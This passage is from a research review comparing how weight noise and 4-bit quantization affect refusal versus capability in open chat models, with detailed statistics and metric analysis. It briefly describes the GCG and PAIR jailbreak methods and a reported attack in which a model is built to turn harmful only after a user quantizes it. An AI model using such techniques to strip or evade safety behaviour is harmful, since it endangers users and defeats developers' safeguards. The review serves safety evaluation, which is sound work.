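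Part of the decline occurred because the models were already less safe before anyone added noise. Training on the strongest examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's ASR from 2.1% to 18.4%. The index fell by 30 points, compared with this 16-point rise, so the noisy copies of the new checkpoint probably lost more safety than the checkpoint itself did. A company that customises a chat model on harmless data should therefore not assume that its copy tolerates as much noise as the developer's original.

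### General knowledge, mathematics and coding under the same noise

Chen and colleagues tested capability much more thoroughly in a study first released in May 2025 as *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* and revised in 2026. They added random noise to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and scored the altered copies on safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Every ability had a basin, meaning that its score stayed nearly constant up to some amount of noise and then collapsed. This contradicts the claim that only safety behaves this way. The two groups probably disagree about the shape of capability curves in large part because they scored capability differently.

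Capability has a flat region too, so the case for robust refusal depends on the relative sizes of the regions. In Llama and Qwen, Chen and colleagues found that safety survived about as much noise as general knowledge did, while coding failed earlier. In those two models, noise that destroys refusal also destroys much of the model's usefulness, and someone who tested only coding would see damage before refusal failed. In Mistral, safety had a clearly smaller region than general knowledge. Noise between the two limits would leave a Mistral model that kept its general knowledge but no longer refused reliably, which is the outcome that worries people who regard safety as fragile.

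Chen and colleagues interpret these results as nested regions. Pretraining creates a large basin for basic capability, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding and safety. The nesting is plausible because a model that can no longer understand a request can't reliably decide whether to refuse it. On this account, refusal can be at most as robust as general knowledge. It could still be more robust than mathematics or coding, because the nesting doesn't determine how the inner basins compare with one another. The parity in Llama and Qwen is therefore the best possible result for safety under this account, and the Mistral result is an ordinary case of a smaller basin inside a larger one.

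The detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B complicate the comparison. Safety stayed constant up to α = 1×10⁻³ and mathematics up to 1.5×10⁻³. By the strictest standard, which allows no change at all, refusal degraded at a lower noise level than mathematics did. The difference may be only one step between the noise levels that Chen and colleagues tested, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

Coding is harder to compare with safety because Qwen's coding score at α = 1.5×10⁻³ is 0.86 in the results table but 0.88 to 0.89 in the accompanying text. If the text is correct, coding had barely changed at a noise level where safety was no longer constant, which is difficult to reconcile with a narrower region for coding. The table's figure would mean that coding had lost two or three points, which would still pass with a tolerance of 5 points.

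Allowing no change is also an especially harsh standard for safety. A refusal score that starts close to perfect has very little random variation, so one newly fulfilled request is enough to end the stretch over which it stays constant. The strict figures do show that "as robust as capability" is too broad a description of Qwen. Its refusal lasted about as long as general knowledge, slightly less long than mathematics and, according to Chen and colleagues, longer than coding. Averaging the tasks into a single capability score would hide these differences.

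Chen and colleagues' noise levels are numerically much smaller than those of Peng and colleagues, who went up to α = 0.5, probably because the units differ. A change of one thousandth relative to each layer's norm would hardly affect a model, so Chen and colleagues' α is probably an absolute amount added to each weight. If typical weights are a few hundredths, noise of 1×10⁻³ is several percent of their size. This conversion puts the two groups' safety basins on a similar scale, but it is too rough to show whether they are equally wide.

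Liu and colleagues' noise tests on Qwen2-7B, an older model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, also support the view that safety is at least as robust as capability, since task accuracy fell more than refusal did. The Mistral result has less support from other studies. Peng and colleagues tested different Mistral models, but the large losses of safety after they removed the system prompts are at least consistent with refusal being less firmly established in this family. A single comparison within one Mistral model cannot show whether the cause is the developer's safety training, the architecture or the choice of test.

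### How many directions are enough

Random-noise results describe the directions that researchers happened to draw, and a model has far more possible directions than anyone can test. A short calculation shows how much a sample can establish. Suppose a fraction p of all random directions leave the model safe at a given noise level. The probability that n independent draws are all safe is pⁿ. If every draw is safe, then with 95% confidence

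p > 0.05^(1/n).

If every sampled direction is safe, the lower limit for p is only 37% with three directions, 69% with eight, and 97% with 100. Peng and colleagues' three directions may be enough to estimate an average index, as their stability check suggests, but they are too few to show that nearly all directions are safe. That requires a sample closer to Bach and colleagues' 100. Showing that more than 99% of directions are safe would require 299 directions with no failures.

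Chen and colleagues also provide a confidence bound over random directions, which is stronger evidence than several curves looking alike. But they claim the bound for noise of σ = 0.01, while they describe sampling α only up to 3×10⁻³. If σ and α are on the same scale, the samples stop at less than a third of the noise the bound is meant to cover. This discrepancy does not undermine the comparison between safety and general knowledge, because the flat regions lie well inside the sampled range, but it does limit how much noise the guarantee can be trusted to cover.

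Even a perfect bound of this type covers only random directions. It does not cover the rounding error of a particular 4-bit format or a step towards another trained model, and it is compatible with the ruinous worst direction that Chen and colleagues found.

### Larger models tolerate more noise

Peng and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B-chat with the 13-billion-parameter version and found a wider safety basin in the larger model. Chen and colleagues also found that stable regions grew with model size, across models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The agreement is reassuring because the two groups measured noise differently. Peng and colleagues rescaled the noise to each layer's norm, so the extra tolerance of their larger model can't simply come from larger weights.

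Most of the models in studies of noise and rounding are small, and some of the largest losses of refusal after quantization occurred in a model with about 1 billion parameters. If tolerance continues to grow with size, these results exaggerate the danger to a 70-billion-parameter model. However, greater tolerance would not necessarily change which ability fails first. If doubling a model's size widened the basins for refusal and mathematics by the same proportion, both would survive more noise but fail in the same order. The order would change only if one ability gained more from size than the other. Measuring the basin widths for refusal and several tasks separately, at each size within one model family, would test this directly.

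### Noise and jailbreak prompts

Noise can also make a model refuse more often. Peng and colleagues ran jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, on LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Other researchers had created the prompts to attack LLaMA2 and Vicuna models, using two methods. GCG searches for a string of tokens, often meaningless to humans, that makes the target model more likely to comply. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies.

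Slightly altered copies of both models resisted these prompts better than the unaltered checkpoints did. The LLaMA2 result is based on only six prompts, all that JailbreakBench recorded as successful against it. Four of them worked when Peng and colleagues tried them, for a starting ASR of 66.7%. With so few prompts, each one changes the ASR by almost 17 points. Vicuna showed the same pattern, which makes the LLaMA2 result less likely to be a fluke.

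The results on these prompts don't show that noise strengthens refusal in general, because attackers fitted the prompts to particular models and JailbreakBench kept the ones that worked. Suppose that noise changes the outcome of some borderline requests and is equally likely to push each of them towards refusal or compliance. A collection of successful attacks will then show mostly new refusals, because it contains few prompts that the model was already refusing. Plain AdvBench requests have the opposite bias. The unaltered models refuse nearly all of them, so any sizeable change in their ASR must be an increase.

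The results of a study that uses only one type of request can therefore reflect this bias rather than a property of the model. A fairer test would include requests that the unaltered model fulfils about half the time, so that the ASR could rise or fall. It would also use new jailbreak prompts that nobody had selected for past success.

Existing jailbreaks are sensitive to changes in the weights, which suggests a simple defence in which the operator adds a little fresh noise to the weights before each reply. This would be attractive only if the noise stayed well inside the flat regions for both ordinary tasks and refusal, and the narrow margins in Qwen's results suggest that the operator would need to choose the noise level carefully. Peng and colleagues call the defence naive because an attacker could look for prompts that work on the original model and on several noisy copies at once.

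## The case that neither is generally more fragile

With 4-bit weights, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost many refusals and Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost none on average. Under random noise, refusal lasted as long as general knowledge in Chen and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models but not in their Mistral model. People who hold the third view expect refusal to weaken in some altered models, strengthen in others and stay the same in the rest, depending on the model and the exact change to its weights. If they are right, no ranking of safety and capability by fragility holds in general, and testing one altered model is a poor way to predict how another will behave.

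Mixed results alone are weak support for this view, because the studies also differ in their prompts, judges and software. Kaya (November 2026) made the most careful attempt so far to hold these constant, comparing each altered model with its own original on the same prompts. Kaya then checked whether artificial weight changes as large as the rounding error had the same effect on refusal as the rounding did.

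### Three models and an 8-bit control

The study covers the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them, but in a private record rather than a public registry.

Kaya tested the models in two settings. In the first, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests, started the reply with a few words of compliance, and checked whether the model continued into harmful content. This tests how easily a model can return to refusing after a compliant opening. In the second, the models received jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each reply did what the request asked. It had a separate label for incoherent text, so that broken models would not be counted as compliant.

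Kaya first tested 8-bit copies, which assign almost the same likelihood to ordinary text as the originals do. Yet when Kaya wrote the start of each reply, only 8% of the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies matched the original's word for word. Rerunning the original produced identical text every time, so the differences did not come from randomness in the software. The judge's verdict differed between the original and the 8-bit copy on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all within the range of chance.

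Counting changed verdicts would therefore have made 8-bit rounding look harmful, even though it had no measurable effect on the rate. For 4-bit copies, Kaya reports changes in the rate, measured on the same prompts and compared with the 8-bit result.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

When Kaya started the replies, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts, compared with 18.0% for the original (an increase of 6.2 points, 95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The rate did not change significantly for the other two models.

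Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which reply came from which copy. By these labels, the increase for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya and the judge differed mostly over replies that reached the 128-token limit. Many of these opened with something like a refusal, began to comply and then broke off. Kaya counted them as harmful, while the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it included the harmful content itself.

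The direction of this shift is much more certain than its size. Kaya labelled every pair where the judge's verdicts differed, and these contribute only about 4 of the 19.4 points. The rest comes from a sample of 50 pairs where the verdicts matched. Half of that sample represents the 393 prompts where the judge rated both replies harmless, so each pair in that half moves the estimate by 2.8 points. Five or six pairs could account for most of the gap between 6.2 and 19.4.

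Llama-3.2-3B changed in the other setting and in the opposite direction. The original complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points when computed from the unrounded rates. The original alone complied with 54 prompts, and the 4-bit copy alone with 13. The 8-bit copy's rate stayed within 1.3 points of the original's. Because the original complied with nearly half the prompts, the rate could have risen or fallen substantially.

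Kaya chose this test after seeing a drop of 14.5 points on 200 other jailbreak prompts. On those 200 prompts, 4-bit Qwen3-4B had complied 10.0 points more often than the original model. On the 400 new prompts, this increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Audits that report the most striking of many comparisons without checking it on a second set of prompts probably exaggerate effects in the same way.

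The 4-bit Llama had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests barely changed. Kaya had not planned the comparison on jailbreak-style requests, but it suggests that the rounding made Llama more likely to refuse prompts written in that style.

"No significant shift" is a cautious description of Qwen3-4B, which probably became slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. Its 4-bit copy complied 3.8 points more often on SORRY-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.0. This matches the 3.8-point increase on the jailbreak prompts. On SORRY-Bench, Qwen2.5-3B also became slightly less safe, complying 3.2 points more often, while Llama became safer, complying 5.0 points less often.

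A loss of general ability does not explain the pattern. Llama had the largest shift on the jailbreak prompts, even though the likelihood it assigned to harmless replies fell the least. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, reduced Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood nearly twice as much as the default format did, but barely changed its rate of harmful continuations.

### Matched perturbations

Two explanations remain. Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding may push Qwen2.5-3B towards harm and Llama-3.2-3B towards refusal, which would make the direction a property of the model. Or the direction may depend on the particular pattern of errors that rounding produced. Kaya added artificial errors to the weights of full-precision models to tell these explanations apart. Each artificial error was a variation on the real rounding error E.

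The **mirror image** reverses the sign of every rounding error, so a weight that rounding raised goes down by the same amount. If size alone mattered, the mirror image would have the same effect as rounding. The **shuffled** versions keep the errors within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights in the group. The **Gaussian** versions keep only the overall size of the error in each row of a weight matrix. The **scaled** versions keep the pattern of the errors but change their size.

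The table gives the change in harmful continuations for Qwen2.5-3B and in compliance with jailbreak prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, in percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
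| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions changed the rate by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. In both models the mirror image moved the rate in the opposite direction, although neither reversal is significant alone. The effect also grew steadily with the size of the real error. Kaya concludes that both shifts come from the specific rounding error rather than a general tendency of the model.

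A simple approximation shows why these results belong together. Let R(θ) be the share of prompts on which the model does harm, and suppose that R responds in proportion to small changes in the weights. Then

R(θ + aE) − R(θ) ≈ a (g · E),

where g lists how strongly R responds to each weight, and g · E multiplies each weight's error by that response and adds up the products. The sum is positive for some patterns of error and negative for others. Reversing the pattern reverses the effect, and doubling it doubles the effect. A random pattern and its mirror image are equally likely, so across many random patterns the effects cancel.

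This approximation predicts an average near zero for any ability, however sensitive, so such an average isn't evidence that random noise leaves refusal unchanged. The spread of the individual draws is more informative. Qwen2.5-3B's six random results have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the real error's result is nearly three standard deviations from their mean. Llama's have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real error's result is less than two standard deviations from their mean. If the draws follow a bell curve, a seventh would land at least as far from the mean as the real error's result about one time in twenty for Qwen2.5-3B and one time in seven for Llama, allowing for the small sample of six.

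Kaya's confidence intervals are narrower than this suggests they should be, because they account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random patterns. For Llama, ordinary 4-bit rounding could act like one more random pattern that happened to have a somewhat worse or better effect than most. That would still support the third view, because it would mean that a perturbation of this size can move Llama several points in either direction and that its size does not determine which.

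The result for Llama is also less clear because its three shuffled versions all reduced compliance, by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real effect. The Gaussian versions raised it by 2.5 points. With three draws of each kind, this may be chance, but the mirror image also changed Llama's compliance only about a third as much as the real error did. Part of the effect therefore seems not to reverse with the error. Kaya estimates that part at 3.3 points, with an interval that just reaches zero. Rounding may make Llama slightly more likely to refuse in general, in addition to the effect of the specific error pattern.

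### What half the rounding error did

The result for the half-size error is the most worrying one for anyone who relies on perplexity. The error reduced the log-likelihood of Llama's harmless replies by only 0.005 per token, raising perplexity by about half a percent. Yet compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points, more than half the drop at full size. The shift was towards refusal in this model, but a perplexity check that missed it would also miss an equally large shift towards compliance.

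Part of the contrast comes from how the two scores respond to changes in the weights. Kaya measured likelihood on the original model's own replies, and no other set of weights is likely to predict those much better than the original does. Almost any change to the weights therefore lowers the likelihood. The real rounding error lowered it by 0.144 per token in Qwen2.5-3B, and the mirror image of that error lowered it by 0.131, although the two moved harmful replies in opposite directions. A score near its peak also falls slowly at first and then faster. Halving Qwen2.5-3B's rounding error cut the loss of likelihood to less than a quarter, and doubling the error multiplied the loss by six, while harmful replies changed roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

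When the errors are small enough, then, refusal will seem to change while likelihood stays the same. This doesn't mean refusal is more fragile than other abilities, since a task score that isn't at its peak could also change in proportion to the error. Kaya ran no task benchmark, so the study can show that likelihood is a poor indicator of changes in refusal, but not whether refusal is more fragile than mathematics or coding.

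### The same number of bits, different results

If the pattern of the error matters, two quantization methods should be able to affect the same model differently at the same number of bits. They did:

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | copy failed | −5.2 |
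| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama, while MXFP4 reproduced it only in Llama. Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model. Its extra half a bit per weight does not explain this for Qwen2.5-3B, because the default method at 5.00 bits still raised that model's harmful continuations by 4.1 points. Kadadekar, using a judge model, found only small changes in refusal in any Q4_K_M model, which gives some independent support for this format. Neither study shows why Q4_K_M should be safer, so the result may not carry over to other models.

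The MXFP4 result for Llama does not fit Kaya's explanation well. In that model, the rounding errors from MXFP4 and the default method are almost orthogonal, with a median cosine of 0.07, yet both methods reduced compliance with jailbreak prompts by at least 10 points. This could be a coincidence, or Llama could have a general tendency to comply less when its weights are perturbed, as its shuffled versions hint. More random draws would help to decide between these possibilities.

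Someone who controls the rounding can choose its effect. As Kaya recounts, Egashira and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once a user quantizes it. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used quantization to improve safety. They took copies of LLaMA2-7B-chat that had become less safe after fine-tuning on data that was up to 20% malicious, and tuned the 8-bit quantization to separate the model's internal signals for harmful and harmless requests. The average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.9% to 47.2%.

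The method Tan and colleagues used also rounds the model's internal signals and relies on a set of harmful requests, so ordinary 8-bit rounding would not repair a model in this way. But their result is strong evidence that storing a model in fewer bits need not weaken refusal before it weakens other abilities.

### Whether quantization acts like random noise

For some purposes, rounding can be treated as random noise. In one test in *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B judged which of two replies was better. Plain 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of its decisions but barely affected its accuracy, because 94 changes went one way and 96 went the other. Kaya's 8-bit copies show the same pattern of many individual changes and no clear overall shift.

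Even a 4-bit copy can be hard to distinguish from another run of the original. When Kaya started Llama's replies and let the software pick words at random, two runs of the original disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy disagreed on 19.4%. A developer who compares single replies from the two models would see many differences and might wrongly blame the rounding.

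In other cases the noise description fails, usually because rounding changes more decisions than noise would. A Gaussian noise model in *The Vulnerability Window* predicted that plain 4-bit rounding would change 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's decisions, but the rounding changed 37.6%. Kaya cites a similar result from Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared real 4-bit error with random weight noise and found that a noise model predicted too few changes in refusal.

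Researchers don't agree on what quantization does beyond adding noise. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose, based on 16 language models, that it shrinks a model's decision margins, meaning how far its preferred option leads the nearest rival. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested this on a small model that makes decisions without writing text, and found instead that the margins moved downwards and became noisier. One small model of a different type can't overturn the earlier result, but it makes a universal rule less likely.

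Rounding and noise can also differ in how much they hurt ordinary tasks. In *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong and colleagues rounded weights and internal signals to 8 bits, then replaced the rounding errors with random noise of the same size. They tested how well each model predicted the last word of a passage. Noise and rounding did similar damage in BLOOM, an older family of open models, but noise did much more in LLaMA. The difference was milder in Kaya's Llama model, where every random perturbation lowered its likelihood at least 1.6 times as much as the real rounding error did.

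Rounding Llama's weights lowered its log-likelihood on ordinary text by 0.038 per token and changed its compliance with jailbreaks by 10.3 points. One Gaussian perturbation of the same size lowered log-likelihood by 0.065 but changed compliance by only 0.3 points. Refusal therefore looks more sensitive than text prediction under rounding and less sensitive under the Gaussian perturbation, so the apparent ranking depends on which perturbation is tested.

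Different rounding patterns do have some effects in common, however. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods tended to do the most damage on the same pieces of text, with an average correlation of 0.82, so some inputs seem vulnerable whichever method a developer picks. This is compatible with Kaya's results if the model and the input determine which replies are easy to disturb, while the pattern of the error determines the direction in which they change.

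### Audits with mixed results

Other audits cover more models than Kaya's study but don't isolate the cause. The mixed results go back to at least 2024, when *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues) tested three base models and five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Models at 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization sometimes improved their scores on ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, trustworthiness dropped markedly. Because the study measured much more than refusal, refusal could have changed at 4 bits even though overall trustworthiness did not.

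In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models, using six quantization methods and four safety benchmarks, including their own set of 1,067 questions. Quantization could reduce safety, but no method was consistently the safest across benchmarks, numbers of bits and models. People labelled only 4,268 of the answers, four per question, so most of the comparison depends on automatic scoring. Inaccurate scoring could change how the methods rank, but it would be less likely to hide a method that was far safer than the rest.

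Prasad and Pal ran nine chat models from six families at three levels of precision and several sampling temperatures, and used six judge models to score about 322,000 replies. Quantization to 4 bits clearly reduced safety mainly in SmolLM3-3B, which was the least safe model to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal suggest that 4-bit weights can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. This is plausible, but a model that starts out safe can still become unsafe, since Kadadekar's most damaged model had refused 94% of harmful requests before quantization.

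*Jagged Robustness* reports safety changes in opposite directions for two 4-bit copies of the same model. The original Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of 300 harmful requests, a plain 4-bit copy fulfilled 19.0%, and an AWQ copy fulfilled 11.0%. If the runs count as independent, each copy is within about one and a half standard errors of the original, so either change could be chance. The 8-point gap between the copies is nearly three standard errors and less likely to be chance. The AWQ copy was safer but lost 5.7 points on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 1.0 for the plain copy. On general knowledge, the AWQ copy lost 1.2 points and the plain copy lost 4.4.

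In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled by 21 percentage points and lowered its score on a coding benchmark by 32 points, from 41.5% to 9.2%. Many of its replies also became repetitive, so the rounding damaged the model generally, and coding suffered at least as much as refusal.

The effect of 4-bit quantization on capability, like its effect on safety, depends on the model and the test. Twagirayezu and Mitra quantized five models to 4 bits with the same method, GPTQ. BioMistral-7B, a model tuned for medicine, lost 19.7% of its score on one medical exam and gained 0.8% on another. Meditron-7B, also a medical model, lost nothing on either.

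Some evidence counts against this view. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization consistently reduced safety in English, Korean and Arabic, with larger losses outside English. Kaya's two main tests use English prompts. If refusal is less firmly established in other languages, English tests would understate the damage, and testing other languages might show a more consistent decline than Kaya's mixed results. Answering the question would require paired comparisons like Kaya's in several languages.

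Results for the key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate signals for text it has already processed, fall between these positions. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded this cache instead of the weights in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But the precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by four bits between model families. Like the results for activation noise, these are indirect evidence about weights. They suggest that some models can lose refusals with little change in perplexity, and that no single number of bits is safe for every model.

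### Averages and individual copies

People who think safety fails first can reasonably reply that a hospital or phone maker runs one copy of one model, so an average shift near zero doesn't help if that copy is among the bad ones. For example, when Kaya started the models' replies for them, the results pooled across the three models showed no significant effect, although Qwen2.5-3B had clearly become worse.

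Even if 4-bit quantization doesn't change safety on average, it can make some copies of a model less safe, and the users of those copies don't benefit when other copies refuse more often. For illustration, suppose the change in attack success across many 4-bit copies averages zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, about the spread among Kaya's random perturbations of Llama. If the changes are normally distributed, about one copy in six becomes at least 5 points less safe, and about one in 44 becomes at least 10 points less safe.

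Averages over prompts can hide changes in the same way. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that, across all quantized models combined, replies switched from biased to unbiased about as often as the reverse, but the switches were more lopsided for particular social groups in particular models. A refusal rate could likewise stay the same while a model complies more with one kind of harmful request and less with another.

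Kaya accepts the practical side of this reply and advises using 8 bits where memory allows and testing each 4-bit copy against its original. The disagreement is about what the bad copies imply. Kadadekar's audit found copies in which refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held up, but a few copies lose capability badly too. In the same audit, text quality collapsed along with safety in AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B predicted ordinary text so badly that Kaya excluded it from the analysis.

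A defender of the first view could make the weaker claim that refusal changes more than task skill does, even if the direction varies. Kaya's results don't refute this. If a model's refusal rate moved by 10 points in either direction while its exam scores stayed within 1 point, its safety would be unstable in the ordinary sense. Testing the claim would require measuring how much task scores vary across the same random perturbations, and Kaya has no task scores.

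Selection may also make safety look more fragile than it is. Developers usually check a quantized copy's perplexity or task scores before releasing it, and discard copies that do badly. They check refusal less often. Even if rounding damaged safety and capability equally often, the copies available for download would include few with ruined capability and many more with weakened refusal. An audit of popular downloads therefore measures the combined effect of rounding and this filter. That combined effect is what matters to users, but a fair comparison of safety and capability would have to include the discarded copies.

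## How the choice of metric changes which looks more fragile

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure fragility rather than from the models. Researchers who find refusal fragile and those who find it robust often score capability differently, use different judges, and calculate rankings from the scores in different ways. Any of these choices can determine which ability appears to fail first.

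### One altered model, several rankings

Liu and colleagues published all the scores needed to redo their comparison for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with random noise at σ = 2. Subtracting each ASR from 100% gives the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful reply, so higher is better, as with accuracy. One way to compare the losses is to divide each score after the noise by the score before it, which gives the share kept. Another is to measure how much the failures grew, counting wrong answers for the tasks and harmful replies for safety.

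| Score | Unaltered | Noise, σ = 2 | Share kept | Rise in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 67.8% | 59.9% | 88% | 24% |
| Non-harmful replies, HarmBench classifier | 89.3% | 83.3% | 93% | 56% |
| Non-harmful replies, Llama Guard 3 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 85% | 168% |
| Non-harmful replies, refusal phrases | 86.7% | 71.7% | 83% | 113% |

Safety is more robust than task skill when measured by share kept with the HarmBench classifier, but less robust with the other two judges. When measured by the rise in failures, safety is more fragile with all three. Someone could therefore defend either view using accurate numbers from this table.

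The two calculations disagree because safety starts from a higher score. A score that starts at s and drops by d loses d/s of its value, while its failures grow by d/(1 − s). A higher starting score makes the first fraction smaller and the second larger. With the starting scores for accuracy and the HarmBench classifier, safety looks more fragile by share kept only if it drops by more than 1.32 times as many points as accuracy. It looks more fragile by the rise in failures if it drops by more than 0.33 times as many. Between those two thresholds, the calculations give opposite rankings, and here safety drops by 0.77 times as many points as accuracy.

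The right calculation depends on its purpose. Someone asking how much of an ability is left would naturally use the share kept, while a company that has to deal with each harmful reply would use the rise in failures.

The result for 4-bit weights is much less sensitive to these choices:

| Score | 4-bit weights | Share kept | Rise in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 65.3% | 96% | 8% |
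| Non-harmful replies, HarmBench classifier | 79.0% | 88% | 97% |
| Non-harmful replies, Llama Guard 3 | 81.7% | 89% | 120% |
| Non-harmful replies, refusal phrases | 77.2% | 89% | 71% |

Safety fell more than capability with every judge and both calculations. By the HarmBench classifier, safety fell by 4.2 times as many points as accuracy, which is well above both thresholds.

The result for Qwen2-7B-Instruct is also the same on both metrics, but in this model capability looks more fragile than safety. At σ = 2 it kept 87% of its task accuracy, and between 88% and 107% of its safety depending on the judge. Its task errors rose by 28%. Harmful replies rose by 27% when judged by Llama Guard and by 20% when judged by refusal phrases, but fell by 16% when judged by the HarmBench classifier. The choice of metric matters little for this model because its accuracy and safety scores both start at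 about 70%.

### Subtracting what guesswork would score

Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a drop from 68% to 60% removes a larger share of a model's accuracy above chance than of its total accuracy. The copy of Qwen2 with 4-bit weights and activations was broken, with a perplexity above 3,200, but it still averaged 31% on Liu and colleagues' eleven tasks, so the floor for those tasks is roughly 31%.

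Subtracting 31 percentage points from each accuracy lowers the share of task accuracy that Llama keeps at σ = 2 from 88% to 78%. This is lower than the share of safety it keeps according to any of the three judges, so task skill now looks more fragile than safety. With 4-bit weights, the corrected share is 93%, still above the 88% to 89% for safety.

But this correction treats the two abilities unequally, because refusal has a floor too. A model with no safety training would still fail to fulfil some harmful requests because they are too difficult for it. The HarmBench classifier, which checks whether the model did what was requested, might mark a good many as unfulfilled. Subtracting this floor would lower the share of safety kept. For the HarmBench result at σ = 2 to equal the corrected task score, a version of Llama without safety training would have to fulfil only about 39% of the requests.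 The true figure is probably higher, since the unaltered Qwen2 fulfils 30% even though it does refuse, but Liu and colleagues did not measure it. It could be measured on a copy of Llama with its refusals trained away.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

There are two common ways to score a model on a benchmark. In a generation-scored test, the model writes a reply and a program or judge grades it. In a likelihood-scored test, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, without having it write a reply, and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability.

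Likelihood scoring is much less sensitive to damage than scoring written answers. Suppose that, after noise is added, a model gives a 90% probability to starting its answer with a stray bracket, 0.4% to the correct letter, and 0.2% to each of the three wrong letters. Likelihood scoring marks the model correct because it compares only the four letters, but if asked to write an answer, the model produces a bracket. The difference grows with longer answers. If each token has a 0.5% chance of containing a mistake that ruins the solution, a 200-token solution avoids such mistakes only 37% of the time.

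Refusal tests are nearly always generation-scored, because a refusal is something the model writes. Comparing a generated refusal score with a likelihood-scored task average therefore makes safety look more fragile. Liu and colleagues' results probably have this problem. The broken copy of Qwen2 could hardly have written correct answers to 31% of questions, so most of their eleven tasks must be scored by comparing the likelihoods the model assigns to listed answers. If they had asked Llama to write out solutions, the 4-bit copy might have lost more than 2.5 points, but it would have had to lose about 8 to match its proportional loss in safety.

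Chen and colleagues had the models generate answers for every ability they tested, which makes their comparison of refusal with general knowledge fairer. They say their capability curves are flat near the checkpoint, while those of Peng and colleagues slope, mainly because the two studies used different scoring methods. When they used a likelihood-based benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's curve also became smooth.

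This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. Chen and colleagues describe the earlier capability tests as log-likelihood benchmarks. Peng and colleagues report using MMLU with five worked examples before each question, but they don't say how they read the model's answers. Many researchers score this version of MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so Chen and colleagues may well be right.

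Comparing the likelihoods of the four answer letters still marks each question as right or wrong. The log-likelihood itself changes a little with every small change to the weights, but an accuracy based on likelihoods can stay flat or slope, depending on how many questions the model was already close to getting wrong. Peng and colleagues also used an older model and three short exams, which could explain their curves as well as the choice of metric could.

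The difficulty of the capability benchmark also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues report that easier tasks such as MMLU tend to have wider basins than harder ones such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A refusal score that fails at the same noise level as MMLU could therefore hold up at a noise level where the GPQA score fails. Much of the apparent difference in fragility between safety and capability may come from the choice of benchmark.

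### Two scoring methods on one damaged model

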